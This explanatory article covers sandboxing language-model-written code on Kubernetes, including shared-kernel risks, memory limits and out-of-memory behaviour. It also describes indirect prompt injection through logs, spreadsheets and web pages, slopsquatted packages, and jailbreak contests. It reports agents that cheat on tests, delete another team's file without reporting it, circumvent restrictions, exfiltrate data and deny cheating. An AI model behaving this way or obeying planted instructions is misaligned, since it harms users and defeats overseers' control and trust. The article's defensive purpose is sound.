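# Sandboxing untrusted code written by language models in Kubernetes clusters: why isolation is needed and what can go wrong without it

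## What happens when a model's code runs in a Kubernetes cluster?

Sandboxing means running a program in an environment that limits what it can reach, change or use up. Web browsers have long sandboxed the pages they load. Sandboxing is now also used for programs written by language models, which other software runs immediately, often before anyone has looked at them. Engineers call such code untrusted because they have no assurance that it is harmless, whatever its author intended.

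Much of this code runs on Kubernetes, open-source software that distributes programs across a group of machines and restarts programs that fail. Each machine usually runs several programs at once, so a script that a model has just written may share hardware with a company's customer database. By default, Kubernetes isolates the two from each other less than the word "container" suggests.

### Machines, pods and containers

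A Kubernetes cluster is a group of machines, and each machine that runs workloads is called a node. A node may be a physical or virtual machine, according to *Nodes*, a page in the Kubernetes documentation. Every node has a supervising program, the kubelet, and a container runtime, which starts and stops containers. A separate set of programs, the control plane, tracks the nodes and assigns them workloads. Clusters can be large. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Amazon with 378 general-purpose nodes, each with 96 virtual processors, in addition to its GPU machines.

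A container is a group of processes (running programs) with its own view of files, other processes and the network. It starts from an image, a package that holds a program and the files it needs. Kubernetes runs containers in pods, the smallest units it schedules. Most pods hold a single container, according to Kubernetes' *Pods*. Containers in the same pod always run on the same node, share an IP address and network ports, and can use the same storage. Containers in different pods have different addresses and normally communicate only over the network.

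When a new pod appears, the scheduler, which is part of the control plane, chooses a node for it in two steps, which the Kubernetes documentation calls filtering and scoring. It drops every node that cannot take the pod, then scores the rest and picks the highest, breaking ties at random. Whether a node can take the pod depends largely on requests, the amounts of processor time and memory that each container can declare. The scheduler compares the sum of the requests on a node with the node's capacity. Yan and colleagues, for example, usually request 2 processors and 8 GiB of memory per sandbox. One type of node in their cluster has enough processors for 46 of these sandboxes but enough memory for only 21, so it takes 21.

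By default, the scheduler assigns pods to nodes without regard to who wrote their code or how much anyone trusts it. An operator can write rules that keep certain pods apart or reserve some nodes for them.

### One kernel for the whole node

To read a disk or send a network packet, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to Google Cloud, the kernel runs in a privileged mode that lets it operate the hardware, and it returns the result to the program. The kernel also isolates processes from each other, for instance by stopping one from reading another's memory.

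In Linux, a container is a set of ordinary processes to which the kernel applies two of its features, namespaces and control groups. Linux has no built-in container object.

Namespaces limit what a process sees. By the definition in *namespaces(7)*, a page of the Linux manual, a namespace wraps a resource of the whole machine so that the processes inside appear to have their own isolated copy. Linux has eight types. Inside a process namespace, a script that lists the running programs finds only those in its own container. A network namespace provides separate network devices and ports, and a mount namespace a separate tree of files. The remaining types cover user and group numbers, the hostname, message channels between processes, clocks, and the container's place among the control groups. (Kubernetes also uses the word "namespace" for a folder-like grouping of its own objects, which is a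 different thing.)

A container need not use all eight kinds of namespace. Yan and colleagues run theirs without a user namespace, so the root user inside the container has the same user number as root on the node, the administrator account with full powers. Root inside the container does lack some of those powers.

Control groups, or cgroups, limit the resources a process can use. In *Control Group v2*, the kernel's documentation, Heo (2015) explains that every process belongs to exactly one group in a tree, along which the kernel distributes processor time, memory and other resources. Kubernetes uses this tree to enforce pods' resource requests and limits, according to its *About cgroup v2*. The kernel slows down a container that reaches its processor limit and kills processes in one that exceeds its memory limit. Heo notes that the kernel sets no limits by default, and that the limits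 on a machine may add up to more than the machine has. Google Cloud adds that there are some resources that neither cgroups nor namespaces control.

Both features are rules that a kernel applies to the processes it runs, and neither creates a second kernel. All ordinary containers on a node, whoever owns them, therefore send their system calls to the same kernel. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* states that "containers are processes running on a shared kernel", which makes them less secure than programs in a virtual machine with its own kernel.

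So the kernel that enforces the separation is also the one that untrusted code makes system calls to. The developers of gVisor, software that handles a container's system calls itself so that few reach the node's kernel, conclude that a workload in an ordinary container is "only one system call away from host compromise". The phrase probably overstates the danger, since they are promoting an alternative and nearly all system calls are harmless, but its logic is sound. Podala Narasimha (2026) likewise observes, more soberly, in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that one kernel vulnerability can be enough for code to get out.

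### From a question to a running script

Software that lets a language model act as well as answer is usually called an agent. A program gives the model a goal, the model chooses a tool and its inputs, and the program runs the tool and returns the result. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. One common tool runs whatever code the model writes.

Suppose a software company sells a data-analysis assistant to several customers. One customer uploads a sales spreadsheet and asks which region's sales fell the most last year. The assistant is an ordinary program in a pod. The model usually runs elsewhere, on GPU machines or at an outside provider, and has no direct access to the file. The assistant sends the model the question and a short description of the spreadsheet, and the model returns text that includes a Python script. The assistant saves the script, runs it in a new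 Python process and waits. The script opens the spreadsheet through system calls, adds up the figures and prints a table. The assistant then adds the script's output, including any error messages, to the model's next input.

Suppose the script failed because the spreadsheet's column is named "Area", not "Region". The model reads the error and writes a corrected script, which the assistant runs. After three or four rounds, the model writes an answer in plain language, and the customer sees only that answer.

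No person reads the scripts along the way. Each result goes back into the model's input, so data that a tool returns can influence what the model does next, as Podala Narasimha points out. For example, a sentence in a spreadsheet cell can affect the next script, which is one reason to distrust the code. The rounds also build on each other because files, installed packages and background processes usually stay in the sandbox from one script to the next.

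According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this loop underlies "a surprising fraction of real-world agent deployments". Chat assistants use it to calculate and draw charts. Coding agents use it to edit a repository, run the tests and read the failures. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for managing such environments, also lists web browsing and "computer use" tasks among its purposes. Podala Narasimha describes agents that maintain clusters and generate scripts to diagnose faults.

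The largest recorded volumes of sandboxes come from companies that build models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a programming task, the score can come from running tests on the model's code. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that evaluations work in much the same way, except that the scores are used to measure the model without changing it. Their platform, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek built for its own use without Kubernetes, starts about 3 million sandboxes a day in a single unit of around 160 nodes. Yan and colleagues counted 3.13 million sandboxes on Kubernetes for 122 training runs over two weeks in October 2026.

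Smaller projects use Kubernetes too, with varying degrees of separation. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) schedules each agent run as a standard Kubernetes Job, an object for work that runs to completion, to avoid the fees of commercial sandbox services. *LEGO-RL* (2026) puts an unmodified coding agent into a fresh sandbox for every trial, on Kubernetes or one of several alternatives. *Avalon-M1* (2026) runs its training environments in Kubernetes pods under gVisor and gives those that execute code a separate sandbox for each session.

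In the traces that Yan and colleagues sampled, sandboxes spent 74 to 91 percent of their time waiting for the model to generate its next action. Idle sandboxes use little processor time, so an operator has good reason to put many of them on the same node. Huang and colleagues report as many as 3,200 containers on one node, so a model's code may share a machine with thousands of other containers.

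### What the script shares with its surroundings

The data-analysis assistant shares its node with fewer but more valuable workloads. The scheduler has placed its pod on the same node as the company's database and a payment service, each of which has its own pod. The assistant runs each script as a process in the same pod and container as itself. Vendors often serve several customers from one cluster, and Kubernetes uses the word "tenant" for a customer or team whose workloads must stay apart from those of others. A common arrangement is to give each customer a separate copy of the program, but to save money, this company uses a single assistant pod for all its customers.

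The script shares nearly everything with the assistant. Both run in one container, so no namespace separates them, and the script runs as the same user unless somebody arranges otherwise. It can open any file the assistant can, including spreadsheets that other customers uploaded. It inherits the assistant's environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys. If Kubernetes has mounted a service account token, the credential that identifies a pod to the Kubernetes API, the script can usually read that too. Both processes use the same IP address, so a connection from the script looks to the database like one from the assistant. They also share one allowance of processor time and memory.

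The script shares processors, memory, disks, the kernel and typically a network interface with the database, the payment service and any other pod on the node. By default, Kubernetes also lets every pod in the cluster communicate with every other, and its name service looks up addresses across the cluster. The script can therefore find the database and try to connect. Whether it gets any further depends on the database's own checks.

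The node provides the container's kernel. The container also mounts file systems such as /proc and /sys, through which the kernel exposes information about the machine. The kubelet and the container runtime run on the same kernel, outside the container, and control every pod on the node.

This design is deliberately simple, and the large platforms avoid some of its sharing. Yan and colleagues run their agent programs outside the sandboxes and issue no service account token to the pods where the model's code runs. Huang and colleagues keep their trusted servers and sandboxes on separate networks and allow traffic between them only through one gateway. These measures remove most of what the script shared with the assistant. Sharing with the rest of the node is harder to avoid. In the Amazon system, the model's code still runs as root in containers on the same kernel as other teams' pods, and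 Yan and colleagues state that they claim no protection against a malicious neighbour.

### Three kinds of harm

Untrusted code could access or interfere with other applications or with the node itself, according to Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox*. On the assistant's node, such code could do three kinds of harm.

A model's code can interfere with other workloads without malice or a security flaw. If nobody has set a limit, an endless loop in a badly written script may use so much of a shared resource that the database slows down or the payment service stops responding. Huang and colleagues expect agents to exhaust resources and corrupt file systems during ordinary training, and they designed their platform accordingly.

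The script can also misuse the pod's existing access without breaking any isolation boundary. It can read another customer's spreadsheet, use the token, or connect to the database with the assistant's password. Namespaces and control groups don't prevent this even when they work as designed, because the pod has that access for the assistant's use and the script runs in the same pod.

Escaping to the node, by contrast, requires a defect or bad configuration in the kernel, the container runtime or the pod's settings. Code that escapes can gain access to the node and to the processes and files on it, including those of the database and the payment service running alongside the assistant. Passwords and network rules that keep other pods out of the database offer little protection against code that can read its files directly from the node.

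## Why treat code written by a language model as untrusted?

Most scripts that language models write are harmless, but occasionally one does something its operator would never have allowed. The model may make a mistake, follow instructions that somebody planted in the text it reads, or carry out its task in a way nobody intended. The code may also install a harmful software package.

### Plain error

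Suppose a customer asks the data-analysis assistant to match clients with their orders, and the model writes a join that pairs every client with every order. If each table has 100,000 rows, the result has 10 billion. The script is valid Python and works on a small test file, but on the real one it keeps allocating memory until something stops it.

Rodionov (2026) had to guard against this kind of failure in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. In the study, OpenAI's coding agent Codex played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must work out, and could write and run Python as it played. Up to 18 games ran at once, in containers on a single virtual machine with 64 GiB of memory. Rodionov capped each agent process at about 5.7 GiB to protect the machine from "rare runaway memory allocations" in the programs that Codex wrote. Without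 the cap, a program that kept allocating memory could have starved the other games, even though no attacker was involved.

Rodionov did not record peak memory use, so "rare" is the only estimate. Ordinary mistakes are much more common. In November 2026, Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, tested Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, on a set of coding tasks. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that about 65 percent of the solutions worked as required and 37 percent passed on security. These figures show that a leading model's code can't be presumed correct, but they are weak evidence of danger to a cluster, because most faulty scripts just stop with an error message and insecure code often does no damage until somebody exploits it.

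### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one body of text, including the developer's rules, the customer's question and the contents of the spreadsheet. It relies on its training to tell which parts to obey. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in what the model reads, and the model follows them.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious instructions into the chat. In an indirect one, the attacker puts them in a file, web page or log line that the model will read while working for someone else. Indirect injection is the bigger problem for systems that run code, because the person making the request may be honest.

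Podala Narasimha gives an example from cluster maintenance in which an attacker who controls one workload has it write a particular line to its log. When an agent later reads the log to diagnose a fault, the line leads it to use its own credentials to delete or reconfigure another workload. A cell in a supplier's price list could similarly mislead the data-analysis assistant, whose next script might then add up sales but also collect other customers' files.

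The security company Zscaler found public websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

Developers measure the risk of prompt injection by attacking their own models. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05 percent of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77 percent of indirect attacks, which arrive through tools or outside content. Two sibling models did slightly better against indirect attacks, at 3.32 and 2.94 percent. The newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 percent of indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests, so nearly 3 in 100 succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

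These figures are shares of attacks, not of ordinary runs. The tests don't measure how often agents encounter planted text in ordinary use. An agent that browses the web all day may encounter it regularly, while one that never reads it faces no such risk.

### Invented and malicious packages

A Python script usually relies on packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that a single command downloads from a public registry called PyPI. JavaScript has a similar registry, npm. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that anyone with an email address can publish on either registry and that neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. Installing a package can therefore mean running a stranger's code.

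Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. An attacker who finds out which names a model tends to invent can register one and publish malicious code under it. This is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. It resembles the older practice of registering misspelled versions of popular package names and waiting for typing errors.

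Churilov asked each of five models about 40,000 programming questions in April 2026 and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries that November. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 percent of package mentions were invented names, and 2.2 to 3.4 percent of answers contained at least one. That is about the level of commercial models in 2024. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of several companies' models at once.

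Only 25 of the 2,282 invented package names had been registered about six months later. At least one of the new owners had uploaded malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect most of the other packages, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of the names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found malware.

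The models in this study answered each question once, without tools. An agent that can look up a package before using it might avoid many of these mistakes, but an agent can also install a package seconds after naming it, with no programmer there to notice an odd name. Checking that a package exists is not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) examined small models that people run on their own computers and found that half of the package names these models made up already existed on PyPI, as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes.

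### Unintended means

A model can also understand its task, write working code and still do damage. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the safety-testing company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, where several teams keep files that their software needs. The agent freed up the space but deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report.

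Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking or cheating. It includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing boundaries that the agent should have respected. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its November 2026 results included 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Such a test only works if the task offers a shortcut, so the rates in everyday work are presumably lower.

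Unintended model actions also occur outside tests designed to catch them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around restrictions or acted on real websites when they should not have, with minimal impact.

### The model is not a security boundary

Developers try to reduce these risks by training models to ignore planted instructions and respect limits, writing rules into the prompt, and using filters to screen inputs for attacks. These measures partly work, and the gap between 0.8 and 18.6 percent in Gray Swan's test suggests how much the choice of model matters.

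Podala Narasimha argues against relying on training and filters for security, because "the model is not a security boundary". A security boundary stops a forbidden action whatever the code attempts. For example, the kernel refuses when a process tries to open a file without permission, and no text in a spreadsheet can change that. Whether a model refuses depends on everything in its input, part of which an attacker may have written. Training and filters make misbehaviour less likely but can't rule it out, and attackers can search for the cases where they fail. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends designing the cluster as though an attacker already controlled the agent completely.

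That paper reports no measurements, but other tests support its premise. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent when the prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under that strictest prompt, and an instruction not to cheat increased cheating in four models.

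Models are also vulnerable to deliberate attacks. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded against every model. In a broader Gray Swan contest in November 2026, participants broke the safeguards of all 24 models, with success rates from 0.3 to 11.4 percent per attempt.

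Sandboxes can fail too, because kernels and container runtimes have flaws, but they fail for different reasons than models do. Text that misleads a model doesn't affect the kernel's checks, so a harmful script still has to get past the sandbox.

### Small chances over many runs

A small chance of harm matters most when a cluster runs a lot of code. If a model's code did something harmful in 1 run out of 100,000, a cluster making 200,000 runs a day would average two harmful runs a day.

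Each run is harmless with probability 0.99999. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 200,000 runs in a day are harmless is 0.99999 to the power of 200,000, or about 0.135. The chance of at least one harmful run that day is therefore about 86 percent.

The volume in this example is realistic. Yan and colleagues counted 3.13 million sandboxes over two weeks, or about 224,000 a day, and one sandbox usually runs many scripts. At DeepSeek's 3 million sandboxes a day, even one run per sandbox would produce 30 harmful runs daily.

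The chance per run is an assumption, but a plausible one. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the company's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 1 in 500,000. The assumed figure lies between those two limits. Churilov's results on packages allow another rough estimate. About 3 percent of answers contained an invented name, about 1 percent of invented names were later registered, and 1 in 25 of the new owners is known to have uploaded malware. Multiplying these gives about 1 answer in 80,000. This estimate treats every invented name as equally common and rests on a single case of malware, so it is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

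Better models reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. If training made harmful runs ten times rarer, the same cluster would still have one every five days on average.

The 86 percent also depends on the runs being independent, and in practice they often aren't. A hundred agents may read the same poisoned web page on the same afternoon. The average would still be two harmful runs a day, but they would come in clusters, with more quiet days in between. Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, show a related effect. A strong injection attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the last two rates would have been about 38 and 99 percent. Repeated attempts therefore helped the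 attackers less than independence would predict, but a hundred attempts still raised their success rate more than tenfold.

### Is it any worse than a colleague's script?

A sceptic could accept these numbers and still find the word "untrusted" excessive. Colleagues also write endless loops, install dubious packages and take shortcuts, yet companies run their code every day without a sandbox. The sceptic could ask why a script that a well-behaved model writes for a trusted employee should be treated differently.

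People often review a colleague's script before it runs on shared machines, whereas an agent usually runs its code at once. The code may do something unexpected even when a trusted user makes an ordinary request. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes asking Claude Fable 5 why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar. He left and came back to find the model opening browser windows on his computer, though he had not told it to use browser automation. It did no harm, but he learned what the code did only by watching it run.

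Language models write code so quickly and in such volume that it is hard to add human review where it is missing. In Endor Labs' test, Fable 5.2 took a median of 1.9 minutes per task, down from 7.2 minutes for its predecessor. Spending one minute reading the code for each of 200,000 daily runs would take more than 400 people working eight hours a day.

Software can do some of the reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an automated search of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. An earlier, much smaller search had found three serious incidents but missed a fourth. Both searches took place after the code had run. Asking the model is no substitute. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not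 admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Exposure to outside text is probably the most important difference. An analyst who finds a strange command in a spreadsheet cell will normally ignore it or ask about it. Podala Narasimha points out that a model does not reliably distinguish instructions from data. A colleague's finished script does much the same thing each time, while an agent writes new code in response to whatever it has just read. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* lists changing dependencies and unpredictable resource use among the ways agents break Kubernetes' usual security assumptions.

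The objection does hold in some settings. Suppose an employee asks for a short script, reads it before running it, and uses it on the company's own data with packages already installed. The model's code can then be trusted about as much as a colleague's. Running code less often also lowers the risk. At 100 runs a day and the same 1-in-100,000 chance, a team would expect one harmful run in about 1,000 days. An ordinary container may well be enough for such work, although a memory limit is still sensible because a bug can exhaust memory without any attack.

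Podala Narasimha offers a more precise test of when injection is dangerous, which Willison popularised and Meta turned into its "Agents Rule of Two". An attack usually does serious harm only if, in a single session, the agent reads text from untrusted sources, can access private data or use special powers, and can send information out or alter other systems. Removing any one of these conditions sharply limits what a successful injection can do. The data-analysis assistant meets all three, since it reads files from outside, can open other customers' spreadsheets and can make network connections. Restricting it to trusted employees would not change that, because an honest analyst can upload a supplier's price list without knowing that its cells contain hidden instructions.

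## How can the code slow down or stop other workloads?

A script can harm other workloads on its node by using up resources they share, even if it never opens a file it shouldn't. Memory shortages cause the most trouble because a program that runs short of memory usually crashes. Kubernetes can cap memory and, with some gaps, processor time, the number of processes and disk space. It has no standard setting for limiting disk bandwidth, network connections or use of the kernel's internal locks.

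### Requests, limits and classes

A container can have a request and a limit for processor time, memory and local disk space. The scheduler considers only the requests, however little the containers actually use, according to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*. A container can use more than it requested if the node has spare capacity, and without a memory limit it can use all of the node's remaining memory.

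The kernel can make a program wait when it reaches its processor limit, but it can't take back memory that the program still needs, so exceeding a memory limit gets a program killed, though not always immediately. In the data-analysis assistant, the script and the assistant share a container, so a script that uses too much memory can stop the assistant for every customer.

Kubernetes' *Pod Quality of Service Classes* also defines three classes of pod. A pod is Guaranteed if every container has a request and a limit for both processor time and memory, and each limit equals its request. It is BestEffort if no container has a request or limit for either resource. Every other pod is Burstable. An operator who wants to fit many sandboxes on a node will usually make them Burstable, with a small request and a larger limit.

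Limits don't reserve memory, so a machine can still run short when several containers grow at once. Rodionov, for example, capped each process in the ARC-AGI-3 games separately, so eighteen games with one large process each could still have used 103 GiB, far more than the machine had.

### What happens when a node runs out of memory

When memory runs short, the kernel first drops cached copies of files, which slows down any program that has to read those files from disk again. If that doesn't free enough memory, processes are killed in one of two ways.

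The slower way is eviction, in which the kubelet terminates whole pods. By default, it checks the node every 10 seconds and starts evicting when less than 100 MiB of memory is available, according to Kubernetes' *Node-pressure Eviction*. It first evicts pods that use more memory than they requested, starting with those of the lowest priority, a number the operator can assign. Among pods of equal priority, it starts with those furthest above their request. Pods that stay within their requests go last. The kubelet doesn't use the quality-of-service class to choose pods, although the class often predicts the result. At the default threshold, an evicted pod gets no time to shut down cleanly.

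The kernel's out-of-memory killer acts faster than eviction, as soon as a memory allocation fails. It scores each candidate process by its share of the node's memory, adds an adjustment that the kubelet set in advance, and kills the process with the highest score. The adjustment is −997 for Guaranteed containers and 1,000 for BestEffort ones. For Burstable containers, it is 1,000 minus the container's memory request in thousandths of the node's memory, with the result kept between 2 and 999. Unlike an evicted pod, a container that loses a process this way can restart on the same node.

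Files can use up memory too. Kubernetes lets a pod mount a volume that is held in memory for speed, and files in it count towards the pod's memory limit. If the pod has no limit, a script that keeps writing temporary files there can use up all of the node's memory. The kernel can't free that memory by dropping the files, since there is no other copy of them.

### How much memory coding agents use

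In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the processor and memory use of the coding agent Claude Code every second as it worked on 144 software engineering tasks. They ran 111 of the tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each task ran in its own container with no resource limits, on a machine with 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory.

The agent program itself used a steady 185 MB or so of memory. When the agent ran a command, memory use typically rose to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and in some tasks to 4 GB. These bursts lasted a second or two, and memory use changed by as much as 3 GB in a second. In the most extreme task, which involved a medical imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB and averaged 264 MB, a ratio of 15.4. Zheng and colleagues give peak-to-average ratios of about 1.5 for serverless functions and 2 to 3 for ordinary online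 services.

The agents used little processor time, averaging 13.2 percent of one core with Haiku and 7.6 percent with GLM, so memory limits how many fit on a machine. If each agent gets enough memory for a peak of 2 to 4 GB, the 128 GB machine holds only 32 to 64 agents, and most of its processors stay idle.

An operator can't easily predict the bursts. They depended on what a command did. Test suites often needed hundreds of megabytes, while Git commands averaged 13.5 MB. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks and had almost no correlation with the length of the conversation. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times and got three different solutions, which took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. Agents also reran failing tests, up to 56 times in a row, and in the worst case this left 502 MB of memory unreleased.

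The study covers one agent program and one set of tasks, and 15.4 is its most extreme case. The general pattern of long quiet periods and short, steep bursts is better supported. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) found it with a different agent. In its example, memory jumped by 469 MB during a command and then settled at about 150 MB while the agent waited for the model.

### Forty sandboxes and a database

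Suppose a node has 60 GB of usable memory. A database requests and uses 30 GB. Forty sandboxes request 0.5 GB each, or 20 GB in total, and have a limit of 4 GB each. The requests total 50 GB, so the scheduler can place all of these workloads on the node.

While all the sandboxes are idle at 0.185 GB each, the node uses 37.4 GB of memory and has 22.6 GB free. Then ten of them start large test suites, and their memory use climbs toward 4 GB each. Total demand rises to about 76 GB (30 GB for the database, 40 GB for the ten busy sandboxes and 5.55 GB for the thirty idle ones), even though no sandbox has exceeded its limit.

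If ten sandboxes each filled memory at 3 GB per second, they would use up the free memory in about three-quarters of a second. Even at a tenth of that speed, they would take only 7.5 seconds, so the kubelet may well not check the node before memory runs out. The kubelet's documentation lists such fast growth as a known problem. The kernel first drops cached files, which may slow the database. By the time the out-of-memory killer has to select a process to kill, each busy sandbox has reached about 2.4 GB.

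The table shows the scores, with each container's memory use given in thousandths of the node's 60 GB. For simplicity, the table treats each container as a single process. The last three rows show how the same database would score if its owner had set its requests and limits differently.

| Container | Memory in use | Adjustment | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Busy sandbox | 2.4 GB | 992 | 1,033 |
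| Idle sandbox | 0.185 GB | 992 | 995 |
| Database, Guaranteed | 30 GB | −997 | −497 |
| Database, Burstable, requests 30 GB | 30 GB | 500 | 1,000 |
| Database, Burstable, requests 20 GB | 30 GB | 667 | 1,167 |
| Database, BestEffort | 30 GB | 1,000 | 1,500 |

A database in the Guaranteed QoS class survives, as do the idle sandboxes, and the kernel kills busy sandboxes instead. It has to kill four before memory demand falls to 59.55 GB and the rest fit. If those four restart immediately, their baseline memory pushes demand back above 60 GB, and the kernel may kill a fifth.

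The kernel first kills a database that requests 20 GB and uses 30 GB, although the sandboxes caused the shortage. If memory filled slowly enough for the kubelet to act, the kubelet would also evict the database first, given equal priorities, because the database would be 10 GB above its request and each sandbox at most 3.5 GB above. With a request of 30 GB, the database would be among the last evicted. The most useful protection in this example is therefore to set the database's request to match its actual use, which reserves no memory beyond what the database already uses.

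Zheng and colleagues found that peak demand occurred less than 2 percent of the time. If each of the forty sandboxes independently spent 2 percent of its time at 4 GB, six or more, enough to overfill this node, would peak together for about 12 seconds a day, and ten or more for less than a second a year. This overestimates the risk from chance alone, since most tasks peak well below 4 GB. The bigger worry is that sandboxes will peak together for a shared reason. In reinforcement learning, for example, a training program may start many copies of the same task together, and their test suites then run at about the same time.

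### Why no fixed limit works well

The operator could lower each sandbox's limit to its request of 0.5 GB. The forty sandboxes could then use at most 20 GB in total, and the database would be safe. But the kernel would kill the test suites in all ten busy sandboxes, including those that would have finished if the node had been less busy.

Alternatively, the operator could request 4 GB for each sandbox. Only seven sandboxes would then fit beside the database instead of forty, and while idle they would together use 1.3 GB of the 28 GB reserved for them. In Zheng and colleagues' most extreme task, reserving enough memory for the peak would leave 93 percent of it unused on average. Setting a 4 GB limit without a request also reserves 4 GB, because Kubernetes normally copies the limit into the missing request.

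A kill can destroy more than the work of one command. In Zheng and colleagues' setup, the agent ran inside the container, so killing the container also destroyed the agent's conversation with the model, and a second attempt might take a completely different route. Running the agent outside the sandbox, as the Amazon system does, preserves the conversation, but anything the sandbox held in memory is still lost.

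The Kubernetes feature Memory QoS makes the choice somewhat easier, because it can slow a container down as it approaches its memory limit, before the kernel has to kill anything. With the default factor of 0.9 in Kubernetes 1.36, slowing starts at the request plus 90 percent of the gap between request and limit, which is 3.65 GB for these sandboxes. That isn't enough to protect the node in the example, because ten sandboxes at 3.65 GB still bring total demand to 72 GB.

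Memory QoS can also reserve memory. Kubernetes (2026) explains that the kernel will then never reclaim a Guaranteed pod's requested memory, and will kill other processes if necessary to protect it. Burstable pods get weaker protection, which the kernel can override in an emergency. Earlier versions gave both types of pod the stronger protection, which left very little memory for the system itself on an 8 GiB node with 7 GiB of Burstable requests. Version 1.37, released in August 2026, turned on Memory QoS by default, but operators still have to opt into the reservations (Kubernetes, 2026).

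### Controllers that follow the agent's actions

Two research systems try to avoid the dilemma by adjusting resource limits as the agent works. Zheng and colleagues' controller, AgentCgroup, gives each command the agent runs its own control group inside the sandbox's group, so a test suite can have a different limit from a file search. When memory runs short, small programs inside the kernel slow or freeze low-priority commands much faster than the kubelet can react. The agent can announce that a command will need a lot of memory. If the kernel kills a command, the agent receives a plain-language message suggesting that it try something smaller.

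The evidence that this works is preliminary. Zheng and colleagues replayed the recorded memory use of three agent runs at 50 times normal speed, one with high priority and two with low. With 1,100 MB available for a combined demand of about 1,233 MB, the kernel killed one of the runs without the controller, but all three finished with it. With 1,300 MB available, the controller cut the time within which 95 percent of the high-priority run's memory allocations completed by 29 percent, from 70.97 to 50.14 milliseconds. The agent didn't necessarily finish its task 29 percent sooner. The test needed a modified kernel.

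TenonAgent, from Zhejiang University, reports that an idle sandbox keeps most of its memory while it waits for the model. Pausing the sandbox doesn't free that memory, so TenonAgent deletes the sandbox and rebuilds it when the next command arrives. It can do this because it keeps the conversation and the working files outside the sandbox. It deletes a sandbox only if the command has finished and nothing that later commands need is still running. In live runs on software engineering tasks, both conditions were met after 93.4 percent of actions.

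How aggressively it deletes sandboxes depends on the node's free memory:

- In the green state there is plenty, and idle sandboxes normally stay.
- In yellow, TenonAgent deletes idle sandboxes that it can rebuild and allows only a few of the active ones to keep growing.
- In red, it starts no new commands and lets at most one sandbox grow.

Before a command starts, TenonAgent uses a statistical model to predict its memory use from the type of command and the task's history, and delays commands that wouldn't fit in memory. In case a prediction is wrong, TenonAgent also withholds processor time from sandboxes whose memory use is growing too fast, since a program can only claim memory while it is running.

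Zhang and colleagues tested TenonAgent by replaying recorded agent runs on small virtual machines. With 4 processors and 8 GiB of memory, a batch of scientific tasks took 7.9 minutes, 5.5 times as fast as the 43.4 minutes it took without any control. Much of the gain came from avoiding crashes, since every failed run had to start again. With 8 processors and 16 GiB, TenonAgent had almost no advantage on a training workload, at 9.3 minutes against 9.6. Simply capping the number of agents running at once also worked fairly well, and TenonAgent was only about twice as fast as the best cap.

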